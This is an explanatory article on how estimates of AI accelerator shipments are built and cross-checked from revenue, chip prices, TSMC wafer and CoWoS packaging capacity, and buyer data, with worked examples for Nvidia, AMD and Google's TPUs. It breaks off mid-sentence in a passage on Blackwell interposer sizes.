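# How estimates of AI accelerator shipments are cross-checked and how their uncertainty is stated

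## What counts as a shipped accelerator

An AI accelerator is a data-centre chip built mainly to train and run AI models. Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) are the best known. Google designs the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and Amazon designs Trainium. The number of these chips affects how fast AI can grow and who controls the computing power behind it, but most of the companies that sell them do not publish how many they sell. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the total from the five largest designers at roughly 20 million by late 2025. Epoch AI, a research group with the fullest public models of the subject, estimated this from company accounts, reported prices and customers' statements, as every outside estimator has to.

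Outside estimates often differ by a factor of two or three. Sometimes the estimators disagree about the evidence, but quite often they have counted different things under the same name.

### From wafer to working chip

A chip begins on a logic wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory prints many copies of one processor circuit. Nearly all the leading chip designers use the same manufacturer, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the wafers and cuts them into individual pieces called dies. TSMC knows exactly what each customer ordered, but it publicly discloses revenue, and outsiders work out the split between customers from trade reports. Accelerators are also hard to count from wafers because TSMC makes phone chips and many other products on the same lines. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 12% of advanced logic output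 in 2025, so a small error in dividing up TSMC's wafers causes a large error in the estimated number of accelerators.

The same four companies used over 90% of two other inputs. One is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes in stacks of up to 16 memory dies and is made mostly by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The other is chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), TSMC's method of joining processor dies and memory. Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* describes the layers of such an assembly. The processor die and the HBM stacks sit side by side on a slab of silicon wiring, the slab sits on a substrate, and solder balls join the substrate to a circuit board. The whole assembly is a package, which is what people usually mean by "a chip". Epoch AI's dataset of chip components measures logic and CoWoS in wafers. It measures HBM in dollars because outsiders mostly work with the memory makers' sales in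 money, though the makers themselves know how many stacks they shipped.

Once the finished package is sold, company accounts become useful. Nvidia reports its revenue from data-centre computing products every quarter. AMD reports a data-centre total that combines its Instinct accelerators with ordinary server processors. Broadcom, which turns Google's TPU designs into manufacturable chips and orders them from TSMC, reports "AI semiconductor" revenue, which covers several customers and includes networking parts. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, the company expected $21.7 billion of this revenue in the last quarter of its fiscal 2026. All of these figures are revenue, not chip counts. Companies do occasionally publish unit counts. Nvidia and Amazon have each given one for particular products, and Cambricon, a Beijing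 designer, lists units produced and sold in its annual report.

Most accelerators reach their users inside servers. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble many of the servers that hold Nvidia's chips, but each firm knows only about the servers it handles. Customs officials record the value of hardware that crosses a border, and outsiders can use these records as another source. The Federal Reserve (2026) uses them to chart monthly world imports of AI-related goods. In October 2026, Epoch AI released a dataset that uses customs records to estimate where the chips went. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the computing power since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including what China made for itself.

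Buyers publish their capital spending but only occasionally a chip count. After delivery, a chip can't be used until it has a building, a server rack and electricity. The outside evidence for this stage is satellite images of the sites and the owners' announcements. AI developers also rent much of their computing power, so a chip's owner is not always its user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a separate dataset of the computing power developers use, regardless of who owns it.

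### The choices that change the number

Shipment totals depend on what is counted as one GPU. A package from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which began shipping in late 2024, holds two processor dies. Nvidia's chief executive has counted each die as a GPU, while Epoch AI counts each package as one. A rack of the most common Blackwell type therefore holds 144 GPUs by Nvidia's count and 72 by Epoch AI's. Nvidia also sells "superchips" that combine GPUs with an ordinary processor. The Next Platform, a trade publication on data-centre hardware, counts the older version, which contains one GPU, as a single GPU, just as it does a card or a module.

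Estimates also differ in which products they count. Epoch AI counts only flagship AI chips. It leaves out gaming and self-driving chips, and it sets sales of Nvidia's L40, a lower-grade data-centre GPU from 2023, to zero because so little is known about them. It also omits Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, Intel's Gaudi and the chips of several start-ups, which it believes make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Their share of units could be larger, because Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, most of them probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's power. The Futurum Group, a market research firm, excluded processors not available for public use, such as those Meta and Tesla design for themselves.

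Cambricon's accounts show how much the range of products counted can matter. Epoch AI calculates from growth rates in the 2025 annual report that Cambricon sold about 38,900 units of all kinds in 2024. It attributes some 25,000 of them to the company's AI accelerator and the other 13,900 to small embedded chips that sold for about 471 yuan (some $65) each. Counting every unit as an accelerator would overstate accelerator sales by more than 50%, though the embedded chips brought in only half a percent of revenue. The split is uncertain because Epoch AI takes its 25,000 from the company's production figure, which also covers every product line. It accepts that figure because outside analysts estimated 25,000 to 26,000 accelerators.

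An estimate must either include or exclude the chips Nvidia made for China. US export rules have restricted Nvidia's best chips since October 2022, and Nvidia responded with slower versions for Chinese customers, first the A800 and H800 and later the H20. Epoch AI puts these at around 15% of Nvidia's sales while they were legal. Their share of units can be much higher, because the H20 cost much less than Nvidia's other chips. The H20 brought in about 13% of revenue from February 2024 to April 2025. At Epoch AI's central prices for 2024, $12,200 for an H20 and $28,200 for an H100 or H200, that is about a quarter of the units, if H100s and H200s made up all the rest. Nvidia's own totals for its recent generations exclude China, so an estimate that includes the H20 should not match them.

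"Shipped" can also mean different things. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the dataset behind most of the figures here, is meant to count chips that have been delivered and are ready for installation, whether or not they are running yet, but the evidence doesn't always allow this. Epoch AI's TPU figures reflect what Broadcom manufactured, while Amazon described its Trainium2 chips as "landed", which could mean delivered or switched on. Cambricon produced 127,673 units in 2025 but sold 117,436, or 8% fewer. And since Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, its running total is the number delivered since its records begin, which is somewhat higher than the number still in service.

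Companies' financial years don't always match calendar years. Nvidia's ends in late January, so its fiscal 2024 ran from February 2023 to January 2024 and covers nearly all of calendar 2023. Its compute revenue was $38.9 billion in fiscal 2024 and $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025, so mistaking fiscal 2024 for calendar 2024 would understate that year's revenue by a factor of about 2.6. Broadcom's quarters run about two months ahead of the calendar. Epoch AI converts both companies' figures to calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales within each reporting period, which assigns slightly too many chips to the early weeks when sales are rising. According to its changelog, its tables have used only calendar quarters since January 2026; older downloads mix fiscal and calendar quarters.

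### Units and H100-equivalents

Adding up chips of very different speeds gives a total with little meaning for computing power, so Epoch AI also reports H100-equivalents, with Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, as the yardstick. The conversion is

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

where both peaks come from the makers' specifications. A seventh-generation TPU rates at about 2.3, Amazon's Trainium2 at about two-thirds, and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 at 0.26.

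Unit shipments and total computing power can grow at different rates, even over a few months. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the mix had shifted to faster models. Nvidia accounted for about half of all units sold by late 2025 but over 66% of the computing power. Epoch AI's cumulative totals for the end of 2025 are about 20 million in both units and H100-equivalents, but this is a coincidence that arises because chips faster than the H100 offset slower ones.

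Growth rates carry the same risk. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson found that the accumulated stock had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. A later Epoch AI analysis, from October 2026, gives a doubling time of nine months. Both figures can be right, because the later one covers the computing power sold in each quarter, and only since 2024.

The H100-equivalent is based on a chip's rated peak speed. Two chips with the same peak speed can differ a lot in memory and in how fast they exchange data with other chips, and both matter when a trained model is serving users. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses an index that accounts for these differences. It found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The H100-equivalent is adequate for comparing shipments, but it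 may be far off as a measure of how much useful work the chips can do.

### Nvidia in 2023: 3.76 million of what?

The most widely repeated early count came from the semiconductor analysis firm TechInsights. Data Center Dynamics reported in mid-2024 that the firm had counted 3.76 million data-centre GPUs shipped by Nvidia in 2023, up 42% from 2022, and 3.85 million for the whole market, including AMD and Intel. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Data Center GPUs Shipments Reached Almost 4 Million in 2023* added Nvidia's revenue, $36.2 billion. These figures are too old to describe current shipments, but they remain the clearest example of estimates that disagree because their definitions differ.

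Dividing the revenue by the units gives about $9,600 per GPU. Morales's *Nvidia shipped 3.76M data center GPUs in 2023* puts the price of an H100 at over $30,000, and Epoch AI's range for 2023 is $27,000 to $35,000. Even the older A100 sold for $10,000 to $15,000. The average is below the price of every flagship Nvidia was selling, so the count must include many cheaper cards.

The average price gives a rough estimate of how many of the 3.76 million units were flagships. Suppose there were just two kinds of product, flagships at price h and cheap cards at price c, with an average price of A. The flagship share of units is then (A − c) ÷ (h − c). If the flagships were H100s at Epoch AI's central price of $30,700 and cheap cards sold for $2,500, the share is about 25%, or some 950,000 chips. If cheap cards sold for $5,000, the share falls to 18%. If cheap cards sold for $2,500 but flagships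 averaged $20,000 because many were A100s, it rises to about 41%, or 1.5 million. The average price alone isn't enough to tell which case is right, but in all three, most of the units were not flagships.

The Next Platform had reached a similar view by a different method. Working from a model by Aaron Rakers, an analyst at Wells Fargo, it guessed that GPUs with HBM and CoWoS packaging made up around a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre units in 2022 and would rise to about a third by 2027. The rest were cards with ordinary graphics memory, priced from about $1,500, that customers bought for running models, encoding video and rendering virtual worlds as well as for AI. It called the split a "wild guess", so the match with the 25% above is only weak support. TechInsights estimated that Nvidia's revenue roughly tripled in 2023 on 42% more units. That puts the average revenue per unit in 2022 under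 $5,000, less than half the price of an A100, which also suggests that many of the units were cheaper cards.

TechInsights' revenue estimate of $36.2 billion is close to the $38.9 billion of compute revenue that Nvidia reported for February 2023 to January 2024. Dividing the $36.2 billion by the price of an H100 gives about 1.2 million chips, but TechInsights counted 3.76 million. Epoch AI ignores the L40, which slightly overstates the number of H100s because L40 revenue is treated as H100 revenue. An analyst forecast that Epoch AI cites put 2023 L40 sales at $2 to 3 billion, which would add 65,000 to 100,000 H100s to the count. Estimates of how many chips TSMC's packaging lines could produce in 2023 also cover only the CoWoS part of TechInsights' total.

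Other counts from the time show similar discrepancies. In GfxSpeak's *Quarterly GPU shipments were down -10%, has seasonality returned?*, the graphics analyst Jon Peddie expected Nvidia to ship "well over 2 million" data-centre GPUs in 2024. That figure has no upper limit, but it would be an odd choice for a fast-growing company thought to have shipped 3.76 million the year before, so Peddie was probably counting a narrower set of products. Wccftech gives AMD about 500,000 units for 2023, while the TechInsights totals leave only 90,000 for AMD and Intel together, a discrepancy that a misplaced zero would explain.

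TechInsights' *Data-Center AI Chip Market* gives a second figure for 2023. It put the market at $17.7 billion, with 65% for Nvidia, 22% for Intel and 11% for AMD. Nvidia's share comes to $11.5 billion, less than a third of the $36.2 billion in the firm's GPU study. The page does not define the market. Intel's share comes to $3.9 billion, but Intel missed a target of $500 million for its Gaudi accelerators in 2024, so most of the $3.9 billion must be something else, presumably server processors doing AI work. TechInsights' later reports do include such processors. Its *Narrative* (2026) covers AI processors and accelerator cards together, a market of $58 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone. All other companies had under 3% of the 2023 market, which suggests that the figure left out Google's in-house TPUs.

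But including server processors makes the market total larger, which can't explain why Nvidia's part of it is so small. TechInsights may have valued bare chips, while the GPU study used full selling prices, or it may have counted only the GPUs it judged to be doing AI work. Someone may also have matched the wrong year. Nvidia's compute revenue for fiscal 2023, which is roughly calendar 2022, was $11.3 billion, close to the $11.5 billion figure. Without a stated scope, the $17.7 billion can't be used to check other estimates.

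### Four places to count from

There are four main ways to estimate how many accelerators exist. A revenue-based count divides a seller's accelerator revenue by an average selling price. A wafer and packaging count estimates how many finished packages TSMC's capacity could have produced. A memory count divides the supply of HBM by the amount in each package. A buyer-side count adds up what customers spent, ordered, installed or announced.

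Estimators seldom keep evidence from revenue, component supply and buyers' spending wholly separate. Epoch AI starts from revenue for Nvidia and AMD, and its *AI chip components documentation* lists checking its sales estimates as one use of its wafer and memory figures. Epoch AI also divides Nvidia's chips among the largest buyers by their share of Nvidia's revenue, then adjusts the shares based on what those buyers reported spending.

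## Counting from revenue and prices

A revenue-based count takes one chip model at a time:

units of a model = accelerator revenue × that model's share of the revenue ÷ its average selling price

The share is measured in money, not chips. The price used to divide the revenue should also be the accelerator revenue that the seller recorded per chip. If a customer pays $45,000 per GPU for a finished rack, some of that money may go to the firm that assembled the rack, and Nvidia records another part as networking revenue. Only the remainder should be used as the price. Sellers rarely publish this figure, so estimators piece it together from press reports, analysts' notes and the cost of parts.

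### Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia's shipments are the easiest to estimate, and Epoch AI has the most confidence in that estimate. The calculation starts from data-centre revenue, which excludes gaming GPUs and chips for cars. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier.

The next step is to subtract revenue from networking, the switches and cables that connect chips to each other. Networking's share of data-centre revenue fell from about 18% in fiscal 2024 to 11% in fiscal 2025, based on Epoch AI's annual figures. It was 20% in the quarter to April 2026, when NVIDIA (2026) recorded $60.4 billion for "compute" and $14.8 billion for networking. Fiscal 2023 has no such breakdown, so the $11.3 billion of compute revenue in Epoch AI's table is based on an assumption that compute was 75% of the total.

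Compute revenue still includes some software and cloud rental, which made up about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion total in 2024. Epoch AI treats 95% to 99% of compute revenue as hardware.

Estimators then divide the remaining revenue among chip generations. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives comment on the mix when they present results, sometimes with precise figures. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, about a third of compute revenue, and its share rose to nearly 70% the next quarter. Other comments are vaguer. Nvidia described H100 revenue as "much higher" than A100 revenue in January 2023, which an estimator has to turn into a percentage. In mid-2025 it put sales of the B300, an upgraded Blackwell, at "tens of billions" of dollars, which Epoch AI read as perhaps half of all Blackwell revenue. For the A800 and H800, the early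 chips for China, Epoch AI relied on China's share of data-centre sales, which was 19% at the time.

A mistake in splitting revenue between chip types changes the total count only to the extent that their prices differ. At Epoch AI's central prices for 2025, moving $1 billion of revenue from the H100 to Blackwell removes 39,000 H100s and adds 27,000 Blackwell chips, which lowers the total by about 12,000.

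### The price of a GB200

Price is the last step and has the weakest evidence. Nvidia sells most of its Blackwell GPUs in GB200 or GB300 systems, which contain one ordinary processor for every two GPUs. The usual form is the NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. Epoch AI collected prices for single chips and for whole racks, including estimates by the bank HSBC and the research firm SemiAnalysis:

| Who gave the price | What it covers | Price per GPU |
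|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chief executive, March 2024 | One standalone B200 | $30,000–40,000 |
| Epoch AI, from the cost of parts | One standalone B200 | $25,000–32,000 |
| HSBC | Half of a two-GPU "superchip" at $60,000–70,000 | $30,000–35,000 |
| HSBC | 1/72 of a rack at $2.6 million | $36,000 |
| Other analysts, mid-2024 | 1/72 of a rack at $3 million | $41,700 |
| SemiAnalysis | 1/72 of a rack at $3.2–3.5 million | $44,000–49,000 |

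The estimate from parts assumes that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make and that Nvidia keeps 75% to 80% of the selling price as gross margin. Epoch AI trusts it less than the others, because Nvidia publishes a margin for the whole company but not for this chip.

The rack prices are too high to use directly because a rack contains networking parts that Nvidia records outside compute revenue. Networking was 18% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter Epoch AI looked at. Nvidia also sells networking equipment that sits outside the racks, so Epoch AI treats 18% as a rough upper limit on networking's share of a rack's price. Removing the full 18% lowers the rack prices to between $30,000 and $40,000 per GPU. Server makers and cloud companies also assemble some racks themselves, and Nvidia earns nothing on the parts they buy elsewhere.

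Epoch AI estimated $35,000 to $40,000 per GPU from the rack prices, then widened the range to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled". The range leans towards the higher reported prices. HSBC's rack price, with the full 18% removed, comes to $29,600 per GPU, which is below the range. If the true average were $30,000, Nvidia would have sold about 24% more GB200s than the middle of the range implies.

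Some evidence suggests that the price range is too high. Nvidia said that by April 2025 the largest cloud companies were deploying almost 1,000 NVL72 racks a week. Epoch AI cites this only to show that racks dominate Blackwell sales, but it can also be used to check the price. A thousand racks a week for 13 weeks is 936,000 GPUs. At $37,200 each, the middle of the range, they would have brought in $35 billion. Nvidia's entire compute revenue for the following quarter, including older chips, was about $34 billion. Deployments are not the same as sales, and the weekly rate may have been a brief peak, but the two figures are easier to reconcile at a lower price.

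Fewer price reports are available for the GB300. HSBC put a rack at $3 million, 15% above its GB200 figure, while Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million per rack. The GB300 costs more to make mainly because each GPU has about 100 gigabytes more memory. At $15 per gigabyte, that adds $1,500 to the cost of the chip and, at a 75% margin, $6,000 to its price. Epoch AI assumed a premium of 10% to 20% over the GB200, which gives a range of $38,000 to $49,000 per GPU.

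Prices also change while a chip is on sale. In March 2024 CNBC reported analysts' estimates of $25,000 to $40,000 for an H100, without separating chips from servers. Six months later the *Financial Times* quoted SemiAnalysis as putting the price at $20,000 to $23,000 after recent cuts. Epoch AI lowers its range from $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023 to $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025. It set the ranges for 2024 and 2025 higher than the reports alone suggested, partly because of the Hopper total that Nvidia's chief executive later disclosed. Its count of H100s is therefore not fully independent of that disclosure.

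The price column in Epoch AI's downloadable data is separate from these ranges, so multiplying the table's units by its prices doesn't recover Nvidia's revenue. The January 2026 version lists the H100 at $25,000 in every quarter. For the last quarter of 2023, it gives 422,172 H100s and H200s and a cost of $10.6 billion. At $30,700, the central price used to estimate the unit count, the same chips cost $13.0 billion.

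### Servers sold whole

Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers, with processors, ordinary memory, a chassis and power supplies. It counts the whole price, except for the networking, as compute revenue. If an estimator divides that revenue by the price of a bare GPU, the GPU count will be too high, because the revenue also includes money paid for the other parts.

SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that the eight GPUs in an H100 server cost $195,000 and the whole server cost $270,000, or 38% more. If Nvidia had sold every H100 in such a server and counted the full price as compute revenue, dividing that revenue by the price of the GPU alone would have overstated the number of chips by 38%.

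The real effect is probably much smaller. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that servers assembled by Nvidia made up 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Parts other than GPUs account for $75,000 of each $270,000 server, or 28%, which makes them about 6% of data-centre revenue. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembled most of the remaining servers and received the revenue for the parts they added. Epoch AI widened its price ranges to allow for the premium instead of modelling it separately. This is reasonable for an effect of 6%, but would not be if Nvidia began to sell most of its GPUs in finished servers.

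### A worked quarter

This example uses the quarter from February to April 2025 because Nvidia's comments on it were unusually specific. Compute revenue was about $34.1 billion. If 97% of that was hardware, hardware revenue was $33.1 billion. Blackwell's share was nearly 70%, and Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales. The calculation assigns the rest to the H100 and H200. The unit counts below use Epoch AI's price ranges, with the geometric mean of each range (the square root of low price × high price) as the central price.

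| Chip | Revenue | Price range | Units at central price | Units across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | $23.2 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 620,000 | 550,000–700,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $10,000–13,000 | 400,000 | 350,000–460,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $5.3 billion | $22,000–30,000 | 210,000 | 180,000–240,000 |

The total is about 1.2 million GPUs. The H20 accounts for a third of the units but 14% of the hardware revenue. Epoch AI's own model is more elaborate and draws its uncertain inputs at random from their ranges, but the arithmetic for each chip is the same.

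The latest quarters are harder to estimate. In May 2026 Nvidia began to divide its data-centre revenue into "Hyperscale", which covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and "ACIE", which covers AI clouds, industry and enterprises. It also restated earlier quarters this way, back to fiscal 2025. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), Hyperscale brought in $60.1 billion and ACIE $47.5 billion in the quarter to October 2026. These figures help to divide chips among buyers, but they don't show how much of the revenue came from chips.

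The May results still gave compute revenue under the old system, but the August press release from NVIDIA (2026) gives $89.0 billion of data-centre revenue without separating networking. An estimator who has only the total must assume a networking share, which has been rising. NVIDIA's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* put networking at $11.0 billion and compute at $51.3 billion for the quarter to January 2026, a networking share of just under 18%, and attributed much of the growth to the links inside GB200 and GB300 racks. The share rose to 20% the next quarter. If it was still 20% in the quarter to October, compute revenue was about $86 billion, but if it had risen to 25%, compute revenue was $81 billion.

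Nvidia's product mix has also changed. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives a first figure for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. The $20 billion is 19% of the quarter's data-centre revenue, but it doesn't separate GPUs from the networking parts and Vera processors in the same racks. Nvidia has also started to sell products that are not GPUs. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* lists racks containing only Vera processors, and the August release announced full production of the Groq 3 LPX, a separate type of accelerator for running models. If Nvidia counts these sales as compute, dividing all compute revenue by the price of a GPU will overestimate the number of GPUs.

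### AMD's combined total

To apply the formula to AMD, an estimator must first separate Instinct accelerators from server processors in the company's data-centre revenue. For 2024, Epoch AI used two statements from AMD: Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion for the year, and MI300 revenue first passed $1 billion in the second quarter. It estimated the other quarters by assuming that Instinct's share of data-centre revenue rose from about 30% at the start of the year to 47% at the end.

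The evidence for 2025 is thinner. US export controls blocked the MI308, AMD's chip for China, in April, and demand for another new model, the MI325X, was weak. Epoch AI estimates that Instinct's share of AMD's data-centre revenue fell to between 25% and 40% in the second quarter and recovered when the MI350 series arrived. For the third quarter, the last in Epoch AI's documentation, the table gives Instinct 40% to 53% of $4.34 billion, while the text gives 35% to 50%. The endpoints of the two ranges differ by only 3 to 5 percentage points, while the ranges themselves are 13 and 15 points wide.

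Prices widen the gap further. The MI300X sold for $10,000 to $15,000, with Microsoft reportedly paying about $10,000, and the MI350X sold for $22,000 to $25,000. The table's range for Instinct revenue in that quarter, $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion, would equal 68,000 to 109,000 chips if all were MI350Xs, or 113,000 to 240,000 if all were MI300Xs. Epoch AI believes that the MI350 series made up most of the revenue, which points to the lower range, but AMD has not published the split between the two.

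One large customer can also shift the average price. The El Capitan supercomputer in the United States used 44,500 units of the MI300A, a version for scientific computing, and AMD delivered most of them in mid-2024. Epoch AI used the machine's cost to estimate a price of $6,000 to $7,500 per unit, far below the MI300X's price. In Epoch AI's January 2026 table, the MI300A makes up about 31% of AMD's units in the third quarter of 2024 but 19% of their value. Dividing the whole quarter's revenue by the MI300X's price would therefore have undercounted AMD's shipments by thousands of chips.

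### Google's TPUs and Broadcom's margin

Google has kept most of its TPUs for its own use, so it has no chip revenue to divide by a price. Estimates of TPU shipments instead use what Google pays Broadcom. This requires estimating Broadcom's revenue from custom accelerators, Google's share of that revenue, and the price per TPU.

Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI semiconductor revenue in fiscal 2024, and its executives said that custom accelerators made up roughly 65% to 70% of such revenue. That gives about $8 billion to $8.5 billion from custom accelerators, for which Broadcom's main customers were Google and Meta. Meta reported spending $987 million with Broadcom, which it disclosed only because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Subtracting that amount leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

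For fiscal 2025, Epoch AI started from Broadcom's $20 billion of AI semiconductor revenue and a 65% share for custom accelerators, which gives $13 billion. To estimate Google's part, it first looked at Google's capital spending, which rose by about 75% in 2025. If Google's payments to Broadcom grew as fast, they reached $12 billion to $13 billion, though the top of that range would leave nothing for Meta. Assuming a 90% share for Google gives $12 billion, and other analysts' models ranged from $11 billion to $13 billion. The uncertainty at this stage is modest, perhaps 10% either way.

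The price is much less certain. Epoch AI adds up a bill of materials for each TPU: the processor die, the HBM, the CoWoS packaging, and a remainder for the circuit board, power delivery, assembly and testing. It then converts cost into price:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

The estimated cost of making the seventh-generation TPU, the v7, is $4,600 to $5,500, but Broadcom's margin adds more uncertainty to the price. A chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $10,000 at a 50% margin, $12,500 at 60% and $14,300 at 65%, and Epoch AI considers all three margins plausible. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in early 2024 that custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall 75%. In 2025 Broadcom repeatedly said that they earned less than that, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. In early 2026 Tan rejected a suggestion of 45% to 50%, and Epoch AI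 interprets his remarks to mean about 60% to 65%. Epoch AI's central estimate of the v7's price is $12,000, with a range of $9,800 to $14,700.

Outside estimates of the v7's price include $8,000 from a semiconductor research firm, $12,000 from the news site The Information, and $13,000 from one analyst. Epoch AI can't easily dismiss the lowest figure, because the same firm's prices for three earlier TPUs closely matched its own. Every $1 billion that Google spends on v7s buys 77,000 chips at $13,000 each, or 125,000 at $8,000, which is 63% more.

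Broadcom's margin is a check on the low price. If a v7 costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make and sells for $8,000, the margin is 31% to 43%, lower than the range Tan rejected. At $13,000 the margin is 58% to 65%, which fits what Tan said. The $8,000 price could still be right if the chip costs much less to make than Epoch AI believes; a 60% margin would require a cost of $3,200. On the evidence so far, $12,000 or $13,000 is more likely.

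The mix of TPU models adds to the uncertainty because their prices differ widely. A billion dollars buys about 83,000 v7s or 244,000 of the smaller v6e. Epoch AI estimates the mix largely from conversations with experts and analysts. It also draws on its understanding that TPU production switches quickly from one model to its successor.

Broadcom's growth makes these assumptions more important. It forecast $21.7 billion of AI semiconductor revenue for the last quarter of fiscal 2026, more than it earned from those products in all of fiscal 2025. HSBC expected Google to account for 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026. If that was right, and custom accelerators were still 65% of AI semiconductor revenue, the quarter would include about $11 billion from Google. If Google spent all of it on v7s, it could buy 850,000 at $13,000 each or nearly 1.4 million at $8,000. Google and Broadcom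 have also decided to sell TPUs directly to other companies, including the AI developer Anthropic, with deliveries expected to begin in 2026. Google's payments to Broadcom will then no longer cover every TPU, and different customers may pay different prices.

### Errors that revenue cannot reveal

In a revenue-based count, multiplying the estimated units by the assumed prices always gives back the original revenue, even if the prices are wrong. If the true average price is 20% below the assumed one, the count is 20% too low, and nothing in the seller's accounts will show the error. A wrong split between generations goes undetected in the same way, and it can hide a wrong price.

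Several published prices can also come from one source. SemiAnalysis supplied both the highest GB200 rack price and the H100 price that the *Financial Times* printed, and Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for Amazon's chips. Reports that repeat or build on the same firm's estimate will agree even if the estimate is wrong.

Cambricon publishes units as well as revenue, so its figures give an idea of how far quoted prices can be from the average. Dividing its 2025 revenue from data-centre products by the roughly 110,000 Siyuan 590 accelerators that Epoch AI attributes to that year gives 58,760 yuan each, or about $8,500. Press reports in September 2025 put the market price at 60,000 to 80,000 yuan. Dividing the same revenue by the middle of that range would have given about 93,000 chips, 16% too few. The likely reason is discounts for large customers, which probably affect other companies'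 prices too, since a few very large customers buy most of the world's accelerators.

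## Counting from wafers and packaging capacity

A count that starts at the factory needs neither the seller's accounts nor a selling price. The usual version works from CoWoS, because nearly every leading accelerator passes through TSMC's packaging lines and few other products do:

units = CoWoS wafers allotted to a designer × packages per wafer × packaging yield

TSMC publishes neither its total CoWoS capacity nor each designer's allotment, so estimators take both from analysts and the trade press. They can calculate the number of packages per wafer from the chip's size. Yield, the share of packages that survive the process, affects the count least. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 95% to 99% for CoWoS-S, the older variant that TSMC uses for Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100, H200 and H20) and most other designers' chips. CoWoS-L, which TSMC introduced for Blackwell, had lower yields at first,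 but they improved during 2025. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, May 2026) suggests that yield now changes a count by only a few percent.

### How many packages fit on a wafer

An interposer is the slab of silicon wiring under an accelerator's dies. TSMC makes interposers on round wafers 300 mm across, and the number that fit on one wafer is the number of packages per wafer. Epoch AI lays out each accelerator's processor dies and HBM stacks, estimates the size of interposer that would hold them, and counts how many would fit inside the wafer's edge.

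*AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes the H100, for example, as having a processor die of 814 square millimetres with six positions for memory around it. Each HBM stack measures about 11 mm by 11 mm. The largest area a lithography tool can print at once is 26 mm by 33 mm. If the die uses the full 26 mm width and has a column of three stacks on each side, the parts together measure 48 mm by 33 mm. Adding 2 mm to each dimension for gaps and margins gives an interposer of 50 mm by 35 mm.

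If the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, a straight grid fits 28 of these interposers. The wafer has enough area for 38, but rectangles waste a lot of space around a circular edge. Analysts put the number for Hopper at 29.

### De Vries-Gao's count of Hopper chips

Alex de Vries-Gao applied the packaging formula in *Artificial intelligence: Supply chain constraints and energy implications* (*Joule*, 2025). He started from analysts' estimates that TSMC produced 126,500 CoWoS wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024. He then took Nvidia's share of the wafers, assumed 29 Hopper chips per wafer, and estimated about 802,000 Hoppers in 2023 and 3.34 million in 2024.

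At 29 chips per wafer, those totals correspond to about 27,700 wafers in 2023 and 115,200 in 2024, or 22% and 35% of TSMC's output. TSMC's output grew 2.6-fold while the number of Hoppers grew 4.2-fold, so much of the growth came from Hopper's rising share. If that share had stayed at 22%, the 2024 count would have been 2.1 million. Each percentage point of TSMC's 2024 output equals about 95,000 Hoppers, so Hopper's share is at least as important to the estimate as TSMC's total output.

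The formula also can't distinguish between products that use the same die, so it counts the H20s for China together with the H100s.

### Seven Blackwells per wafer or fourteen

For Blackwell, de Vries-Gao assumed 7 packages per wafer, while the bank Morgan Stanley estimated 14. 10,000 wafers would therefore make 70,000 Blackwells by the first figure and 140,000 by the second.

The size of the package favours 14 interposers per wafer over 7. A Blackwell GPU has two processor dies, each close to the largest size a tool can print, and eight HBM stacks. With one die above the other and a column of four stacks on each side, these take up about 55 mm by 52 mm. A wafer fits 16 interposers with 2 mm of extra room in each direction, but only 12 with 5 mm more width and 4 mm more height. A few millimetres change the count by a quarter, but 14 is in the middle of this range, and 7 would require a much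 larger interposer.

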